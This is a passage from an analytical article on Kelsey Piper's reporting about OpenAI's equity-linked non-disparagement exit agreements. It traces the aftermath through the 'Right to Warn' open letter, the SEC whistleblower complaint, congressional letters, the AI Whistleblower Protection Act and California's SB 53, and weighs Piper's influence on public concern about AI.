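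In his statement, "this" could mean the clause or the threats. His signature is good evidence that he knew about the clause, especially since it was unusual enough that a lawyer should have pointed it out to him, but it is weak evidence that he knew about the threats.

Kwon is in a more awkward position because he and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's head of personnel, had signed a separation letter that plainly told employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. It is hard to see how anyone could read that letter and not understand that condition. Lightcap had signed the agreement containing the ban on criticism.

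The most direct later accusation came in April 2025 from Todor Markov, one of 12 former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit mission. Markov declared to the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large share of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so a victory for Musk could cost him a lot of money. Goldman's article gives no evidence for the accusation, and OpenAI did not respond to it directly.

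Other testimony concerns Altman's honesty in general. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reported. In an exchange that was not about the exit agreements, a lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, and he replied, "I do not think so," according to Kate Hairsine of Deutsche Welle.

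A story from the New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, comes closer. Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, discovered that a deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with another company. Altman denied that the provision existed, even when Amodei read it aloud to him, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this. Amodei offers the story as an example of dishonesty, but it could also be that Altman did not know what was in his own contracts, which is roughly his defence over the equity.

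None of this shows that Altman knew about the threats before the spring of 2024. At best, he signed documents granting sweeping powers over his employees' pay without finding out what those powers were.

### How unusual the terms were

Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, told her it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity.

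Much of the rest was fairly normal. Nondisclosure agreements and secrecy about tender offers are common in technology companies. McKenzie pointed out that companies often offer laid-off employees severance pay in return for a promise of silence, and Piper agreed that offering money for a non-disparagement agreement would have been unremarkable. She disapproved of the practice, but thought the story would not have drawn so much attention without the threat to vested equity.

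OpenAI's departing employees stood to lose pay for work they had already done, whereas someone who turns down severance loses a payment they were never owed. This gave the employees a legal argument, because a contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, which lawyers call consideration, and OpenAI gave them only what they already had. The company could reply that the equity had come with the 60-day condition, so letting people keep it was worth something, but that reply works only if a "general release" can include a lifelong ban on criticism that nobody had mentioned to employees when they joined.

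It is often unclear what violates even an ordinary non-disparagement clause, or whether a company can enforce it (IT Brew, 2024). In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that protects workers' right to organise, severely restricted these clauses in severance agreements, though its decision did not cover supervisors. The former employee at METR had received legal advice that the whole OpenAI agreement was probably unenforceable, but few people leaving a job would want to test that in court with millions of dollars at stake.

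### Whether the release was real

Some former employees received an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a weaker commitment than cancelling it. Others received a release only from the bans on criticism and on recruiting former colleagues. The agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, so the legal force of a one-sided email was uncertain.

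The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but this was a rough guess from a list of former staff, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. The post found only five people who had publicly reported their release. It proposed that anyone who was free to criticise OpenAI should announce it, so that silence from the others would suggest they were still bound. But people who had been released might also have stayed silent. One former employee received the release but noticed that he still could not admit the agreement had existed, and spoke about it only after asking OpenAI for permission.

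Piper joined the discussion and wrote that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release told her they had received it, and many others confirmed it afterwards. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but could get a release by asking. She knew of exceptions where the promise was mutual, including Sutskever's agreement and probably those of Anthropic's founders.

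Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed an exit agreement and been released from it, also thought most of the problem was over. He called the agreements highly inappropriate, but argued that enforcing one would have looked so bad for OpenAI that an agreement's main effect depended on how constrained the person who signed it felt. Some may never have noticed the clause. His argument is a sensible correction to the more alarming readings of the contract, although people who feel constrained will keep quiet whether or not the company would sue.

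The release left a bigger gap over tender offers. Piper asked whether OpenAI had barred former employees from selling or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but not someone who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Piper urged OpenAI to promise that it would not exclude anyone from selling for either reason. The company made no such promise in the statements it gave her that May.

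### How Piper got the story

The evidence existed largely because a few employees had insisted on dealing with OpenAI in writing. Piper read their emails with the human resources department and told McKenzie that the company kept suggesting a phone call. The most effective employees declined, listed their objections to the contract and asked for answers by email. Piper could later use these emails to show what OpenAI had told people, without relying on anyone's memory.

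Piper compared the documents. The exit contract offered departing employees their own vested equity in exchange for signing. In the second set of papers, sent to the man who had challenged the first, OpenAI instead used the threat about tender offers and cited its incorporation papers as its authority. Piper read the incorporation papers, confirmed that they gave OpenAI the powers it claimed, and checked who had signed them. She then messaged her boss, on a Sunday night, to ask for a call.

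Before publishing the first article, Piper emailed OpenAI, telling it exactly what she planned to report and asking to see the agreement. She got no reply. She thought someone might have spoken to her off the record a few years earlier, when technology companies and reporters were on better terms, and OpenAI might then have fixed the policy before the story ran.

Vox published the key documents with the second article and added three versions of the exit papers the next day, so readers could check Piper's account of the terms. The emails came from people who had saved them, often during a dispute, so readers could not tell how typical they were. On the podcast, Piper also slightly overstated how far back the equity threat went, saying that people who had left over the previous seven or eight years had faced it. Kwon dated the provision to 2019, and a former employee from 2017 wrote that OpenAI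 was then still a nonprofit and had given him no equity.

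## Effects on employees' rights, law and public understanding

### The open letter

On 4 June 2024, 18 days after Piper's first article on the exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

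The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone except their employer. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared did not involve any.

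"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" set out four principles for AI companies to accept. A company would not ban criticism about risks or punish critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit". It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would let staff voice concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth principle went furthest, allowing employees to publish confidential information about risks once other channels had failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel existed, they could go straight to the public.

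The letter does not mention Piper or Vox, although its first principle would prohibit the practice she had exposed. Signatories already knew of the practice first-hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identified as one of the organisers, had refused to sign the agreement, and Jacob Hilton had signed one. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, attributed the four principles to the agreements and to OpenAI's firing of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

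Piper probably helped the letter more by freeing people to sign it. If OpenAI had not released Hilton from his agreement, signing a public complaint might have breached it. Kokotajlo would have been free to speak anyway.

Platformer warned that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan noted in a letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI that Microsoft had since reversed its denial (Warren and Trahan, 2024). A former employee who had accepted the ban could not safely have made even this modest allegation.

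Anthropic changed its own terms that summer. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements but had been removing them since 1 June. He said that the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. The removals began after Piper's articles and before the open letter, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the scandal at OpenAI prompted them.

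### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements broke an SEC rule that bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency. The Washington Post reported the letter on 13 July.

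*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the whistleblowers' law firm, KKC, lists four violations in OpenAI's agreements. The agreements banned criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC, and they required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also had to keep the agreements secret and give up the rewards that Congress created for successful whistleblowers.

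Piper had shown OpenAI using people's pay to stop them criticising it in public. The whistleblowers accused it of obstructing reports to the government, which could break the SEC's rule even if the company stopped threatening anyone's equity.

The whistleblowers gave the SEC their own documents, so they did not depend on Vox for evidence. But their lawyer acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Warren and Trahan, that OpenAI might be making reforms "in light of public disclosures of their illegal contracts". Piper's reporting was the main public disclosure of those contracts by July. The lawyer argued that publicity was not enough. He wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure clause, make the company tell past and current employees about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

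### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent Altman three letters that summer. Brian Schatz and four other senators sent the first (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote next, and Warren and Trahan followed a week later.

| Letter | Questions about the contracts | Sources cited for the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz and four colleagues, 22 July | Would OpenAI confirm that it would not enforce the bans on criticism? Would it drop other penalties for critics, such as blocking them from tender offers? | Piper's article on the leaked documents |
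| Grassley, 1 August | Had OpenAI rewritten its agreements? How many employees had asked to give information to federal authorities, and had it let them? | The SEC complaint, the open letter, the Washington Post and CNN |
| Warren and Trahan, 8 August | What had OpenAI told staff about the changes? If the employee handbook and a contract conflict, which one governs? | Piper by name, CNBC, a post by Altman and the SEC complaint |

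The clearest sign of Piper's influence on Congress is the tender-offer question, in which five senators asked OpenAI for almost the same promise she had urged it to make two months earlier.

Jason Kwon replied to the senators for OpenAI on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan, he wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, told them so in May, and sent another message in July. His statement was firmer than some of the emails former staff had received in May. The senators deserve some of the credit for getting OpenAI to put this in writing to Congress. Warren and Trahan still wanted to see the messages and the revised documents.

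Kwon also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff concerns, which OpenAI had introduced in March 2024, two months before Piper's first article.

Grassley would probably have taken an interest in OpenAI even if Piper had never written about it. He wrote that he had been warning about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade, and the whistleblowers had sent him their letter to the SEC. In September 2024 Saunders testified at a Senate hearing on AI, which kept the former employees' complaints before Congress.

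### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025 Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with three Democrats and two other Republicans. One of the Democrats was Schatz, whose letter had cited Piper's article.

The Senate bill would forbid employers to punish workers for reporting an "AI violation" or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation could be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Including such failures addresses the open letter's complaint that whistleblower laws don't cover risks that are still legal. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real.

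A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the worker could usually sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same rights, and no contract could waive them.

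The bill would have given OpenAI's former employees only limited help. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers at the worker's own company, but not to journalists, so it would not have protected Piper's sources for talking to her. If OpenAI had cancelled Kokotajlo's equity because he refused to sign the agreement, he would have had no obvious claim, because refusing to sign a contract is not reporting a danger. But if he had signed and later warned Congress about a dangerous model, the bill would have barred OpenAI from using the agreement to punish him.

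Senator Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in June 2025 that 22 groups had endorsed the bill. But a year later it was still in the committee that had received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, therefore offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the bill as of 6 October, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), so the protections were not law at that point.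 A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

Piper's connection to the bill is indirect, and the bill's text cites no journalism. Senator Grassley's office justified it by pointing to AI companies' "alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements", a practice Piper did more than any other reporter to expose. But Grassley's letter the year before had drawn on the whistleblowers and the Washington Post. Campaigners connect the bill to her work more openly. Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for the law with Kokotajlo's choice between his equity and his freedom to speak, and link to Piper's first article.

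They also have newer examples. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Cases like this will probably matter more to Congress as the 2024 contracts get older.

### California's SB 53

California acted before Congress did. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and it took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

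California's law offers narrower protection than Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a danger must be catastrophic to qualify, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected a model to injure 20 people could report a "substantial and specific danger" under the federal bill, but that danger would fall below California's threshold. The state law also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not protect an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem.

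*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced these weaknesses to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and removed safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a little strong for a law that protects the people most likely to know about a catastrophic risk. But most signatories of the open letter wanted much more, including the right to go to the public.

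SB 53 came 16 months after Piper's articles, so the timing alone is poor evidence that they influenced it. By then legislators had also heard from the open letter's signatories, the SEC whistleblowers and three groups in Congress.

### Piper's own measure of influence

Piper told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that a single 2,000-word article rarely changes a reader's understanding of a subject. She thought broad coverage could make AI safety work seem normal to the family and friends of the people who do it. People who leave good software jobs to study how AI might kill everyone can explain the choice more easily if their parents have read about the problem on an ordinary news site.

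This theory is plausible but hard to test. The effect would show up in whether people took or kept jobs in AI safety, but the person who read the article would often be their parent or friend, who had long forgotten it.

There is better evidence that people in the field found Piper's work useful. The Effective Altruism Handbook, a set of readings for newcomers to the movement, included her 2018 explainer, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has also used it. Organisers evidently thought it explained their worries well. This is weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone, since people who open the handbook are already curious about the movement. The Berkeley centre is also not a neutral judge, because Piper quotes its founder, Russell, in the article.

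A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that Piper's approach would persuade specialists. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory materials on AI safety. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by others in their field. The two lowest-rated pieces were by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, both of whom Piper drew on in her explainer that year. Gates and Burns did not test anything by Piper, who wrote for a general audience.

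Surveys of how people came to AI safety can help a little more, but only if they name particular writers or publications. Even then, a respondent may name a friend who got the idea from an article.

### Public concern

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026). Piper set out to explain a similar fear in 2018, when she was still asking readers to take it seriously.

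Piper can have directly caused very little of this concern. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 73 percent is nearly 200 million people. Future Perfect's most popular articles reached millions. Even if one of her articles had reached 3 million American adults and made every one of them newly concerned, which no article does, it would have raised the national figure by only about one percentage point.

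Her indirect influence could have been larger, because journalists, congressional staff and scientists read Vox. But much else happened between 2018 and 2026. ChatGPT let people see for themselves what the technology could do. Hinton and Bengio warned the public about it. AI companies said openly that they were trying to build systems smarter than people, and then gave the public reasons to distrust them, some of which Piper uncovered.

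A poll cannot separate these causes. To estimate her share, researchers would have to compare people who had read her work with similar people who had not, and follow both groups long enough to see whether any difference lasted. No known study has done this.
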